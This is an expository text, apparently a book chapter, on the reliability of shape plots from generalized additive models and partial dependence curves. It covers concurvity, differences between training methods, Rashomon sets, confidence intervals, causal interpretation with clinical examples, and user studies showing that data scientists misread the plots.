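If a hospital stores the same test result in two columns, GAMs fitted to its data can make identical predictions but have contradictory plots. Features that are correlated but not identical can cause similar contradictions, and so can different training methods.

### Concurvity

Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every record, and the outcome rises by 1 when both rise by 1. The GAM

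a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

makes the same predictions for every value of a. With a = 1, the curve for x1 has a slope of 1 and the curve for x2 is flat. With a = 0.5, both have a slope of 0.5. With a = 3, the slopes are 3 and −2, and a doctor who saw only the second plot would conclude that a high test result is a good sign. All of these plots are exact.

*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that there would be just two equally good models if each could use only one of the columns. A GAM can use both, so there are infinitely many.

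Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define concurvity as the existence of curves, not all zero, that cancel out for every record:

constant + g₁(x1) + g₂(x2) + … = 0

Adding these curves to a fitted GAM changes its plots but none of its predictions. In the example, g₁ is x1 and g₂ is −x2. Concurvity can also occur between uncorrelated features, as in a test by Siems and colleagues where x1 was normally distributed around zero and x2 was its absolute value. A V-shaped curve for x1 can then give the same values as a straight line for x2.

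Exact concurvity is unusual, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Suppose x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is x1 plus noise with a variance of 1. A model that predicts x1 has an average squared error of 1, and a model that predicts 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has an average squared error of 1.05. With 100 test records, chance variation in the comparison is about as large as that difference, so an analyst could prefer the wrong model.

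Even a model's random starting weights can change its curves. Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural GAMs on California house prices, changing only these weights. The importance of strongly correlated features varied considerably between models. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, so each feature looked more influential than it was.

### Several GAMs for the same defendants

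Chang and colleagues tested whether different ways of training a GAM produce the same curves. They used ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, ranging from 457 to 284,807 records, and repeated the training on five random splits of each. The main methods were the EBM, splines, boosted stumps (trees with a single cut, trained with XGBoost) and FLAM, which fits step-shaped curves and penalises every change in height. They also built a greedy EBM, which always adds a tree for the feature that currently reduces the error most, instead of taking the features in rotation.

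| Method | Average AUC, ten datasets | AUC on COMPAS data | Fidelity score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 0.743 | 38.1 |
| Boosted stumps | 0.866 | 0.745 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 0.743 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 0.742 | 53.8 |
| Greedy EBM | 0.862 | 0.745 | 22.8 |

The four main methods have average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. On the COMPAS data, the greedy EBM gave race almost no effect, while splines and FLAM gave it a clear one. An analyst can't use accuracy to choose between them, because their AUCs differ by at most 0.003 and each varied by about 0.015 between splits. An analyst also can't simply discard one odd method, because which methods agree depends on the feature. FLAM agreed with splines about race, but it gave a defendant's length of stay no effect on risk, while splines gave it a strong one.

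The greedy EBM's curve for race is flat because the algorithm fits stronger features first, and race has a modest effect compared with the others. Correlated features therefore account for much of what race could have explained. The model's predictions can still differ by race through those features, though an auditor might take the flat curve to mean that it treats racial groups alike. Chang and colleagues give zip code as an example of a feature that could hide racial bias. They prefer models that spread credit across many features, because a visible race effect prompts someone to investigate, but they admit that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causal truth.

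They then compared the two EBMs' predictions for different groups using cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. The greedy EBM's loss was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, who were only 31 of the 6,172. Their average loss was 0.470 with the ordinary EBM and 0.500 with the greedy one, a total difference of 0.93 across all 31. A single defendant could account for nearly all of that difference if the ordinary EBM gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% and the greedy one gave it 20%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the greedy EBM's loss was 2.3% lower. These groups are too small to show that greedy training harms minorities.

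The researchers also used census data on income, where the groups are larger. The greedy EBM's loss was 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". But it was also 5.3% higher overall, so by this measure the two models weren't equally accurate, even though their AUCs were 0.928 and 0.930.

### Testing methods on curves that are known

To find out which method's curves are closest to the truth, Chang and colleagues took the real features from six datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known curves.

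1. Train a model on the real outcomes and treat its curves as the truth.
2. Use that model to generate new outcomes for the same records.
3. Train every method on the new outcomes and measure the average gap between its curves and the true ones.
4. Give the method with the smallest gap a score of 100 and the one with the largest gap a score of 0.
5. Repeat with five different models as the truth, and keep each method's worst score.

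The last column of the table shows these worst scores, averaged over the six datasets. FLAM and boosted stumps did best, with the EBM and splines well behind. The scores are relative, so 38.1 doesn't mean that 38.1% of the EBM's curves were right. A method could score 0 with a small error if all the others had smaller ones.

Each method recovered the true curves better when that same method had produced them. When the true curve for systolic blood pressure was a smooth spline, the EBM and the boosted stumps learned a false jump at 225 and a false drop at 175. In the real data, the EBM's curve has dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those values. The false jump and drop weaken that explanation, because they show that tree models can produce abrupt changes at two of those values even when the outcomes have no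 thresholds there.

Splines tend to make the opposite mistake and smooth over real jumps. They also had the largest mismatch between accuracy and fidelity, so choosing a GAM by its AUC was most misleading for splines.

Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based GAMs are the most trustworthy. Coauthor Caruana helped develop the EBM, and the study came out of an internship at Microsoft Research. The final ranking adds up each method's places on six criteria, and the lowest total is best. The EBM has 12.5 and boosted stumps have 13. But one criterion favors models that spread their predictions over many features. Without it, boosted stumps would rank ahead of the EBM, with 9 to its 11.5. Rudin prefers models with few features, so she would presumably reject that criterion, and no benchmark can settle whether it belongs in the ranking.

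Curves can also differ between models trained with the same algorithm. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues trained 92 EBMs on a year of bicycle rentals. They varied which features they left out, how many heat maps they included, how finely the curves could bend and which curves could only rise or only fall. The plots looked quite different, although every model explained at least 83% of the variation in rentals. Because 83% is a minimum, some models may have been noticeably more accurate than others.

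### Four sources of error in a computed curve

Curves computed from a black box vary for the same reasons, because another black box with the same accuracy may behave differently. The computation adds errors of its own, since an analyst averages over a limited number of records. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate these errors for partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE). They compare the curve an analyst would compute from a trained model with the curve of the true function. At any point, the average squared error is

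(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the error that remains after averaging the model's own curve over many training sets. A method that always smooths over a real jump has this kind of bias.
- Estimation bias is the average gap between the computed curve and the model's own curve. For PD it is zero if the analyst uses records that the model wasn't trained on. ALE can still have some, because its intervals have a finite width and may contain no records.
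- Model variance is how much the model's own curve changes from one training set to another.
- Estimation variance is how much the computed curve changes if the analyst keeps the model but averages over different records.

The model 2·x1 + x1·x2 from the four-record example can illustrate estimation variance. Its ICE curves rise by 2 or by 3. If both are equally common, the individual rises have a variance of 0.25, so an average over n records has a variance of 0.25/n. With 100 records, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.05 from the correct rise of 2.5. If a model has no interactions, a single record is enough to find the shape of the PD curve.

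ALE needs more data because each interval has its own average. With 250 records and 100 intervals, each average uses only two or three records.

Analysts disagree about whether to compute these curves on the training data or on holdout data, which is kept out of training. The model may have fitted chance patterns in the training data, but holdout sets are usually much smaller. Heiß and colleagues compared both options in simulations with known functions. They also tested cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains five models, each on four of the parts, computes each model's curve on the part left out of its training, and averages the five curves.

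The table shows results for one feature, using boosted trees that the researchers had deliberately overfitted to 1,250 records.

| Records used for the curve | PD: total variance | PD: estimation variance | ALE: total variance | ALE: estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,250 training records | 0.086 | 0.003 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| 250 holdout records | 0.112 | 0.015 | 4.66 | 3.14 |
| Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

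Using training data caused negligible bias, even for overfitted models. The number of records mattered more, especially for ALE, so Heiß and colleagues consider it safe in practice to use the training data. Cross-validation reduced the variance further because the errors of five models partly cancel. For well-tuned models, the choice usually made little difference.

Cross-validation is better suited to learning about the data than to explaining a model already in use, because the averaged curve describes five other models.

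Error bars on PD curves can also be too narrow if an analyst resamples the records but keeps the model fixed. On the training data, about 97% of the variance came from differences between trained models, which this method leaves out, and only 3% from the choice of records to average over.

Repeated training can't reveal bias either. In another simulation, two interacting features had a correlation of 0.9. For well-tuned boosted trees, the PD curve for one of these features had an average squared error of 0.301 on holdout data, and about 96% of that was squared bias. With eight times as much data, the error was still 0.180. The error for ALE, measured against the true ALE curve, was 0.047 with the smaller dataset and 0.005 with the larger one. These results fit the earlier warnings about how trees extrapolate, although the simulations had few features and tested only two types of model.

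### What an interval around a curve covers

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, ask how much a model's results would change if the same kind of model were retrained on a newly collected dataset. The usual way to estimate this for an EBM is to retrain it on many resampled versions of the data and measure how much the results vary. In their simulations with 1,000 records and 5 to 20 features, the 95% intervals from this method were far too narrow, containing the true value only 29% to 51% of the time.

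Their solution changes how the model trains. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to a running total. The new method uses an average, so that after b rounds

new curve = (b − 1)/b × old curve + λ/b × new tree

where λ is the learning rate. All the trees so far count equally in this average, so each new one changes the curve less as their number grows. The curve settles down to a limit that the researchers can work out mathematically.

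The limit is too low. For example, suppose the true height at some point is 1 and each tree fits the remaining error perfectly. The curve then settles at the height c where c = λ·(1 − c), which gives c = λ/(1 + λ), or half the true height when λ = 1. The method corrects for this by multiplying the result by (1 + λ)/λ. Fang and colleagues also give a version that avoids this correction by ignoring a feature's earlier trees when it fits a new tree for that feature.

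In the limit, each height on the curve is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data. This leads to a formula for the interval:

height ± 1.96 × noise × √(sum of the squared weights)

Here noise is the standard deviation of the outcomes around their true averages. In a plain average of n outcomes, every weight is 1/n, and the formula reduces to ± 1.96 × noise/√n. The software groups each feature's values into at most a few hundred bins, so computing an interval takes no longer with more records.

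In the same simulations, intervals from the second version contained the true value about 95% of the time, but they were about five to seven times as wide as the resampling intervals. The new model was also less accurate than an ordinary EBM in these simulations. Its typical error was 0.66 with 5 features and 1.00 with 20, compared with 0.51 and 0.58 for the EBM. On four real datasets, Fang and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to the other methods.

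The mathematical guarantees apply only if the true function is additive and its curves have no jumps. They also require the features to be distinct enough, which rules out severe concurvity, so they don't apply where curves are hardest to determine. The method doesn't yet handle yes-or-no outcomes such as death or reoffending, which the researchers leave for future work.

An interval also doesn't account for the choice of method. If the outcome rises by 1 when the two equal columns both rise by 1, a greedy algorithm that breaks ties in favour of the first column, x1, gives it a slope of 1 each time it is retrained. An EBM gives x1 a slope of about 0.5. With plenty of data, the intervals might run from 0.98 to 1.02 for the greedy algorithm and from 0.49 to 0.51 for the EBM. Each correctly describes what its own method would do with new data. More data of the same kind would narrow both intervals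 but wouldn't make them overlap.

The same could happen with the race curves. If the greedy EBM's curve were flat in every new sample of defendants, its interval would be narrow and close to zero. A reader might take this as strong evidence that race doesn't matter, although splines trained on the same defendants would still show an effect.

### Penalising curves that overlap

Siems and colleagues try to prevent concurvity during training. They minimise

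prediction error + λ × average |correlation| between the contributions of each pair of features

where λ here sets the strength of the penalty. For two equal columns, the contributions a·x1 and (1 − a)·x2 are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, unless a is 0 or 1. The penalty therefore pushes the model to use one column and ignore the other. This rules out slopes such as 3 and −2, but nothing in the data favours either column, so the choice depends on the random start. When the correlation was 0.9 and only x1 affected the outcome, the penalised models were more likely to pick x1.

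On the California house price data, the penalty made feature importances more consistent across 60 random starts. The curves for population and households no longer cancelled each other out, and both contributed little. The typical prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. For correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, the importances fell into two clusters, because some models relied on one feature and some on the other. Someone who trained a single model would see clear curves and wouldn't know that another start could have given the other feature most of the importance.

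The penalty can also make a correct model worse. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The correct contributions then have the same correlation, so the penalty counts against them. A strong enough penalty could lead to a model that uses only 1.9·x1, which predicts nearly as well but hides the effect of x2. If x2 were race, this would be the problem Chang and colleagues warn about in sparse models. Siems and colleagues note that their penalty doesn't directly force models to use fewer features, and leave its effect on fairness for future research.

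### Exploring the Rashomon set of GAMs

Another approach is to look at all the good models at once, which together are called the Rashomon set. Zhong, Chen and colleagues approximate this set for GAMs whose curves are made of steps in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023). If the positions of the steps are fixed, each model is a list of step heights. The good models then form a region around the best one, and an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) approximates that region well.

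The example with a correlation of 0.9 shows why the region is stretched. The best slopes are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Lowering one slope by d and raising the other by d increases the average squared error by 0.2·d², while raising both by d increases it by 3.8·d². If the analyst accepts an increase of 0.05, each slope can move by 0.5 when they move in opposite directions, but only by about 0.11 when they move in the same direction. The data therefore determine the sum of the slopes much more precisely than their difference.

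Zhong and colleagues can use the ellipsoid to calculate the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any good model. In a diabetes dataset, they accepted models with a loss up to 1% above the minimum, and glucose was the most important feature in all of them. That is stronger evidence that glucose matters than high importance in one model would be.

The set can also be used to check whether a curve can be edited without losing accuracy. One model's blood-pressure curve had a jump at about 60. The researchers requested a curve with the jump removed by raising the steps on one side. No model in the approximated set matched it, and the closest one kept a small jump. But when they required the curve never to rise, they found a good model within 0.04 seconds. Caruana's edits to the pneumonia model were not checked this way, although a doctor who thinks the data are misleading may deliberately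 choose a model outside the set.

Zhong and colleagues also examined an intensive-care model whose curve dips suddenly at a PF ratio of about 330. The PF ratio measures how well a patient's lungs get oxygen into the blood. They sampled 10,000 models from the approximated set, and 7,012 had a downward jump at the same place. In some of the others, the curve jumped upwards. Only 0.012% of the records fell in that bin, or about three patients if the dataset had the 24,508 records that Chang and colleagues used, so changing the curve's height there hardly affects the loss.

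Chang and colleagues found a drop at 332 in the same feature and traced it to the way the dataset fills in missing values. That should involve many more than three patients. The two studies may have divided the feature into different bins. The figure of 7,012 out of 10,000 is a share of the models in the ellipsoid, not a 70% probability that the dip is real, and it depends on the tolerance, the bins and the penalties used in training.

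An interval shows how one method's curve would vary with new data, while the Rashomon set shows how much good models differ on the data at hand. The set changes little when a few records are altered, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). For error rates, this is because changing 10 records out of 1,000 can change any model's error rate by at most one percentage point. A model within two points of the best before the change is therefore within four points of whichever model is best afterwards.

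The GAM version of the set includes any model with the right form and a low enough loss, whichever algorithm produced it, so it covers some of the variation between methods that an interval leaves out. But it contains only additive models with the chosen steps, and there are so many possible ways to place the steps that Zhong and colleagues don't know how a person could comprehend them all. It also leaves out black boxes that predict equally well but use interactions, and their PD curves may differ again.

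## Whether a curve can be read as a fact about the world

Even if every accurate model had the same curve for blood pressure, the curve might not show what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure. A model learns which outcomes go with which feature values, given the care patients received and the way staff kept the records. This is why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data. Curves from intensive care contain similar patterns, and the evidence for what causes them varies widely.

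### A drop at 332

Chang and colleagues found that predicted risk in MIMIC-II, an intensive-care dataset, drops sharply at a PF ratio of 332. The ratio measures lung function, but the drop comes from how missing values were handled. Doctors usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332.

Suppose 100 patients have a recorded ratio of 332, and 90 of them never had the test. If 5% of the untested patients die and 15% of the tested ones, the average risk at 332 is 6%, while patients at 331 and 333 have a risk of about 15%. The drop improves the predictions overall, because most patients with this value are at low risk. But it is badly wrong for the ten patients whose measured ratio was 332, and it would be wrong for many more if the hospital started testing everyone.

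The evidence for this explanation is strong. The drop is at exactly the value used to fill the gaps, and the EBM and FLAM both show it, though they train their curves very differently. Splines can't drop so abruptly, so their curve is distorted between 300 and 600 instead and underestimates the risk of patients in that range.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes a way to check such cases. Before training an EBM, the analyst adds a large number to every filled-in value, so that a filled-in 332 might become 10,332. The plot then has separate sections for patients whose values were measured and patients whose values were filled in. The check is more useful when software estimates each missing value from the patient's other features, because the estimates are spread along the axis and can cause spikes that a single average would not explain.

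### Dips at 175, 200 and 225

Chang and colleagues think the EBM's dips near systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225 probably come from treatment thresholds, because patients just above each value get more aggressive care and so end up safer than those just below it.

The explanation is plausible, but Chang and colleagues don't compare the dips with records of who was treated. Their main evidence is where the dips are, which could partly be coincidence. A dip at a random position has a 40% chance of falling within 5 units of a multiple of 25, so three independent dips would all be that close about 6% of the time. The false drop at 175 and false jump at 225 in their simulation also weaken the case. The simulation kept the real patients' features, so something about those features, such as a shortage of patients with very high pressures, may cause abrupt changes at these values.

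The dip at 200 has no such counterpart in the reported simulation. An analyst could test the explanation by plotting the share of patients who received drugs for high blood pressure against blood pressure and checking whether the share jumps at the same three values.

### Round numbers and treatment records

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test for other features in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They found jumps and unexpected falls in the risk curves of pneumonia patients, then used simulations to show how a treatment rule can produce both. Lengerich and Caruana also co-wrote the study by Chang and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent.

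An invented blood marker illustrates their idea. Without treatment, a patient's risk of death in percent is twice the marker level, so it is 10% at a level of 5 and 14% at 7. With treatment, it is 10% at every level. Doctors should therefore treat patients above 5. If they wait until 7, the risk in the records climbs to almost 14% and then drops to 10%, and patients between 5 and 7 run an avoidable risk. If doctors follow the rule loosely, so that the share of patients treated rises evenly from none at 6 to all at 8, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop, peaking at about 12% at 6.5 and falling to 10% by 8.

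Lengerich and colleagues then developed tests that automatically search an EBM's curves for jumps and humps. To test for a jump, they replaced it with a straight line and compared how well the original and altered curves fit the recorded outcomes. To find humps, they looked for places where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. They ignored dips with higher risk on both sides, because those usually mark the healthy range.

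Three versions of the MIMIC dataset, each with between 24,509 and 76,540 hospital stays, cover three decades at one hospital. In all three, the risk of death rises once blood sodium exceeds the healthy range of 135 to 145, but starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, which includes treatment records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards.

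High creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function. In the newest data, risk is highest when creatinine is moderately raised, between 3 and 5. Use of a slow, continuous form of dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with lower creatinine might benefit from this treatment.

Because of the treatment records, these explanations are better supported than the one for blood pressure. The sodium pattern also appears in all three versions, so chance is an unlikely cause, though a recording habit at the one hospital could also produce the same pattern in all three. The creatinine curve fits its explanation less closely. If the extra dialysis at 3 saved many lives, risk should start to fall there, but the range of highest risk begins at that point. People on long-term dialysis can also have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, which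 would both lower the curve at the highest levels and increase the recorded use of dialysis.

Even a correct explanation wouldn't show that doctors should treat patients earlier. In the invented example, the drop at 7 correctly shows that treatment lowers risk by four points for patients at that level. Treatment would lower risk by only one point at a level of 5.5, and it would do harm below 5. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow patients from before treatment, will be needed to establish that thresholds cause worse outcomes. They also warn that some apparent jumps may come from sparse data.

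The curves also changed over time. The steep rise in risk with blood urea is smaller in newer versions of MIMIC than in the oldest, and the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 are smoother, though one at 80 remains. Human biology hardly changed in those years, so the older curves must have partly described the hospital's care, its records or its mix of patients.

### When partial dependence has a causal meaning

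Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for partial dependence (PD) is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula gives the average outcome if everyone's feature X were set to a value v:

average outcome if X = v for everyone = Σ over c of (share of people with C = c) × (average outcome among people with X = v and C = c)

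where C is a suitable set of other features. A good model predicts the average outcome for people with given feature values. Setting X to v in every record and averaging the predictions therefore carries out this calculation, with all the other features as C.

An invented drug shows why the adjustment matters.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who get the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
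|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 50% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Mildly ill | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The drug lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in both groups. But 42% of the patients who take it die, compared with 28% of those who don't, because most of those who take it are severely ill. If a model has learned the four death rates, its PD curve correctly falls from 40% without the drug to 30% with it. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, the best possible model predicts 28% without the drug and 42% with it. The PD curve then describes the model accurately, but a doctor who read it as the drug's effect would withhold a useful drug.

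A PD curve therefore needs to meet several conditions before anyone can read it as an effect:

- The model must predict average outcomes well, including for the altered records. Patients of every kind must therefore occur at every value of the feature, or the curve will rely on extrapolation.
- The other features must account for every common cause of the plotted feature and the outcome.
- None of the other features may be a consequence of the plotted feature.

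The last two conditions make up Pearl's back-door criterion, which uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A back-door path is any route from the feature to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature. The adjustment has to block every such route, and including more features can sometimes open one. In a diagram from Zhao and Hastie, X4 affects both X1 and the outcome, so an analyst studying X1 has to include it. But X3 affects X1 and X4, and X5 affects X4 and the outcome. Among people with the same value of X4, X3 and X5 become related, which creates a new link between X1 and the outcome. Including X3 or X5 removes the link, but the analyst can do this only if the data contain one of them.

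No measure of accuracy can show whether these two conditions hold. Zhao and Hastie admit that the causal assumptions in their own examples are subjective judgements. They used data on 506 areas around Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices, assuming that pollution doesn't influence the other features. The PD curves stayed roughly flat until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then dropped. The individual curves from a random forest dropped at the same point. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or some unrecorded difference between the areas caused the drop.

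It can also be hard to judge whether the model is good enough. Zhao and Hastie drew PD curves for how acceleration affects fuel economy in a dataset of cars. The effect was small in all three of their models, but its direction differed between them.

The same conditions apply to transparent models. A GAM's shape function is its PD curve shifted up or down by a constant, so it is no more causal than a curve from a black box. Pearl's formula concerns average outcomes, so for a yes-or-no outcome the curve has to show probabilities, but most medical GAM plots show log-odds.

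### How adjusting for a consequence hides an effect

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure from 160 to 140, and the risk of a stroke depends only on blood pressure. The risk is 12% at 160 and 8% at 140, so the drug prevents four strokes in every 100 patients. A model with both features can predict perfectly from blood pressure alone:

risk in percent = (blood pressure − 100) ÷ 5

The PD curve for the drug is flat because the calculation changes whether each patient takes the drug but leaves their blood pressure as recorded. The accumulated local effects curve and the shape function in a GAM that uses this formula are flat too. All three plots represent the model accurately but don't show the drug's real benefit. If doctors gave out the drug at random and the analyst removes blood pressure from the model, the PD curve falls from 12% to 8%, as it should.

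*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) describes PD as showing a natural direct effect, the effect of changing one feature while all the others keep their original values. The paper proposes a total dependence plot, which also changes the features that the first one affects. For the drug, the analyst would lower each treated patient's blood pressure by 20 before running the model, and the plot would show the fall from 12% to 8%. The 20 has to come from a causal model, which the black box doesn't provide.

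The direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston data, houses further from the main employment centres cost more. But in Zhao and Hastie's random forest, predicted prices fall with distance when the other features stay fixed, and most of the fall happens very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie think buyers would pay more to live near work, all else being equal, but that areas near the centres have other disadvantages, such as crime. A city planner and a buyer comparing two otherwise identical neighbourhoods would need different curves.

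Reading all the plots of a single model in the same way is therefore risky. If age raises blood pressure, a model that includes both may show the full effect of blood pressure, because it adjusts for age, but its age curve leaves out any effect that age has through blood pressure. To see the full effect of age, the analyst would need another model that excludes blood pressure and other consequences of ageing.

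Treatment thresholds cause a different problem. In the example with the blood marker, treatment is a consequence of the marker and isn't among the features, so the adjustment is correct. A patient whose marker rose from 6.9 to 7.1 would become safer, because doctors would start treatment. The drop in the curve is a causal effect under current care, but it would disappear if a hospital used the model to decide that patients above 7 didn't need treatment. Deciding whom to treat requires a different curve, one that shows the risk without treatment.

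### Plots as a source of errors and hypotheses

Few people who draw these plots claim that they prove causation. Wright and colleagues say that prediction methods don't by themselves help researchers understand diseases or identify risk factors, and Zhao and Hastie say that PD curves shouldn't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. The argument for the plots is that they show people what to investigate. An analyst can see that a sudden drop at 332 is suspicious without a causal diagram, and a table of accuracy scores would never have revealed the drop.

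Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose that social scientists train a model that predicts new cases well, use PD, accumulated local effects and SHAP to suggest relationships, and then test those relationships with established causal methods. They argue that a real causal relationship should predict outcomes nobody has seen yet, and that social scientists rarely check this. But the check can mislead if researchers apply it to one feature within a larger model. The stroke drug would fail, because it adds nothing to the predictions once the model has blood pressure.

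*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) separates auditing a model from learning about the world, and says researchers often confuse the two. It argues that, with a suitable method, a scientist can use a model to estimate properties of the joint distribution of the data, such as how average risk varies with sodium, and can state how uncertain the estimate is. A joint distribution describes how often different values occur together, so even knowing it exactly would not show what happens when somebody changes one of them.

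Sceptics reply that plots don't distinguish errors from discoveries. The drop at 332 and the dip at 200 are both sudden falls in a curve. Telling them apart requires knowing how the dataset was prepared, which no plot of the model shows. Doctors can also think of a reason for almost any shape. If a curve has dozens of bends, some will lie near a familiar threshold by chance, and a plausible explanation may discourage people from checking the treatment records.

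### Reliable models and faithful explanations

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) turns this objection into a general argument. Scientists often train an accurate model, explain it with a method such as SHAP, and present the explanation as a finding about nature. This requires checking that the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful to the model. Oh and Jin argue that neither check tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, so passing both, even perfectly, can't justify a claim about causes or mechanisms.

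DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on new images from the same sources. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The positive and negative images came from different places, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

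More testing caught that problem, but it can't catch a false clue that holds everywhere the network is tested. If sick patients were always positioned differently for the X-ray, a network that relied on position would make the same predictions as one that relied on the lungs, so every test would give both the same score. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient in the position used for healthy ones. They could position a patient that way deliberately or find a hospital that positions everyone alike.

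Oh and Jin then suppose that a model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models could still calculate the same outputs by different internal steps, so a faithful description of one model's steps might not describe nature.

This last case weakens claims about mechanisms more than it weakens shape plots. If a model gave the right outcome for every input, including inputs created by an experiment, its curves would correctly show what happens when someone changes one feature and holds the others fixed, whatever its internal steps were. Doctors often need to know only what such a change would do. But nobody could know the model was right about the experimental inputs without running experiments or making causal assumptions, so Oh and Jin's main point still holds.

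It is also consistent with Zhao and Hastie's result. The PD curve for the first drug can be read as causal only because somebody knows that severity affects both treatment and death and that the drug doesn't affect how ill patients were beforehand. Oh and Jin argue that a scientist who builds causal assumptions into the model itself has supplied the structure rather than discovered it. That is true, but a model with known structure can still provide numbers nobody knew. In the drug example, the diagram shows which features to adjust for, and the ten points come from the data.

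Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but only if a scientist connects them to existing theory, to evidence from better-understood systems or to a possible test. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes similar steps, in which a physicist identifies a behaviour of the model and then relates it to knowledge of the field. If neither step is possible, according to the paper, a model is often better used as a tool for scientists than as a scientific model.

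By this standard, the fall in risk at a sodium level of 150 is a reasonable hypothesis, because Lengerich and colleagues connect it to a known treatment and to records of its use. A hospital could test it by randomly assigning patients with sodium between 145 and 150 to earlier treatment or to usual care. The blood-pressure dips have not yet even been compared with treatment records.

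## What readers take from the plots

Chang and colleagues traced the drop at a PF ratio of 332 to filled-in values because they noticed it, doubted it and checked how the dataset was made. Both camps assume that other readers of a GAM's curve or SHAP values will do the same.

A reader can feel that they understand a model, predict its output for a given record, or notice when it is wrong, and none of these guarantees the others. For example, a doctor could read from the asthma plot exactly how much asthma lowers the predicted risk, feel confident that they understand the model, and still send asthmatics home. The pneumonia example supports transparent models only if doctors notice the mistake.

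### Six problems in an income dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with shape plots. Six used a GAM from InterpretML and five used SHAP with boosted trees. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with about equal accuracy.

The researchers built six problems into the task, based on interviews with other data scientists. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. Predicted income then spiked at 38. Participants answered a question related to each problem and got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests.

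| Problem | What there was to notice | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in ages | A spike at exactly 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." appear as different kinds of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns record education, so each looks less important | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Weekly hours are divided at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
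| Old data | A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Explanations of 20 wrong predictions don't show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

A reader can doubt a model trained on 1994 data without seeing a plot. But participants noticed something wrong only 11 times out of a possible 44 for the four problems in how the features were recorded. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and concluded: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot was faithful to the model and the participant read it correctly, but they mistook an error in the data for a fact about income.

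### What the vertical axis means

Eleven people are too few to compare two tools, so Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists, each of whom saw plots from either the GAM or SHAP. GAM users correctly answered more questions about reading the plots, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. These results favour transparent models, but the two packages draw their plots differently and were used to explain different models. Three of the researchers, including Caruana, had helped develop EBMs or the InterpretML software.

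Neither group understood the plots well. When the researchers asked what the score axis on the shape plots represented, 1.9% of participants explained it accurately and 7.5% partly. Another 43% repeated the axis title, and the rest didn't understand it. Many participants thought such scores were the model's predictions or the recorded outcomes. Someone who mistook scores for predictions could read the +0.35 at age 86 on the pneumonia model's age curve as a 35% risk of death.

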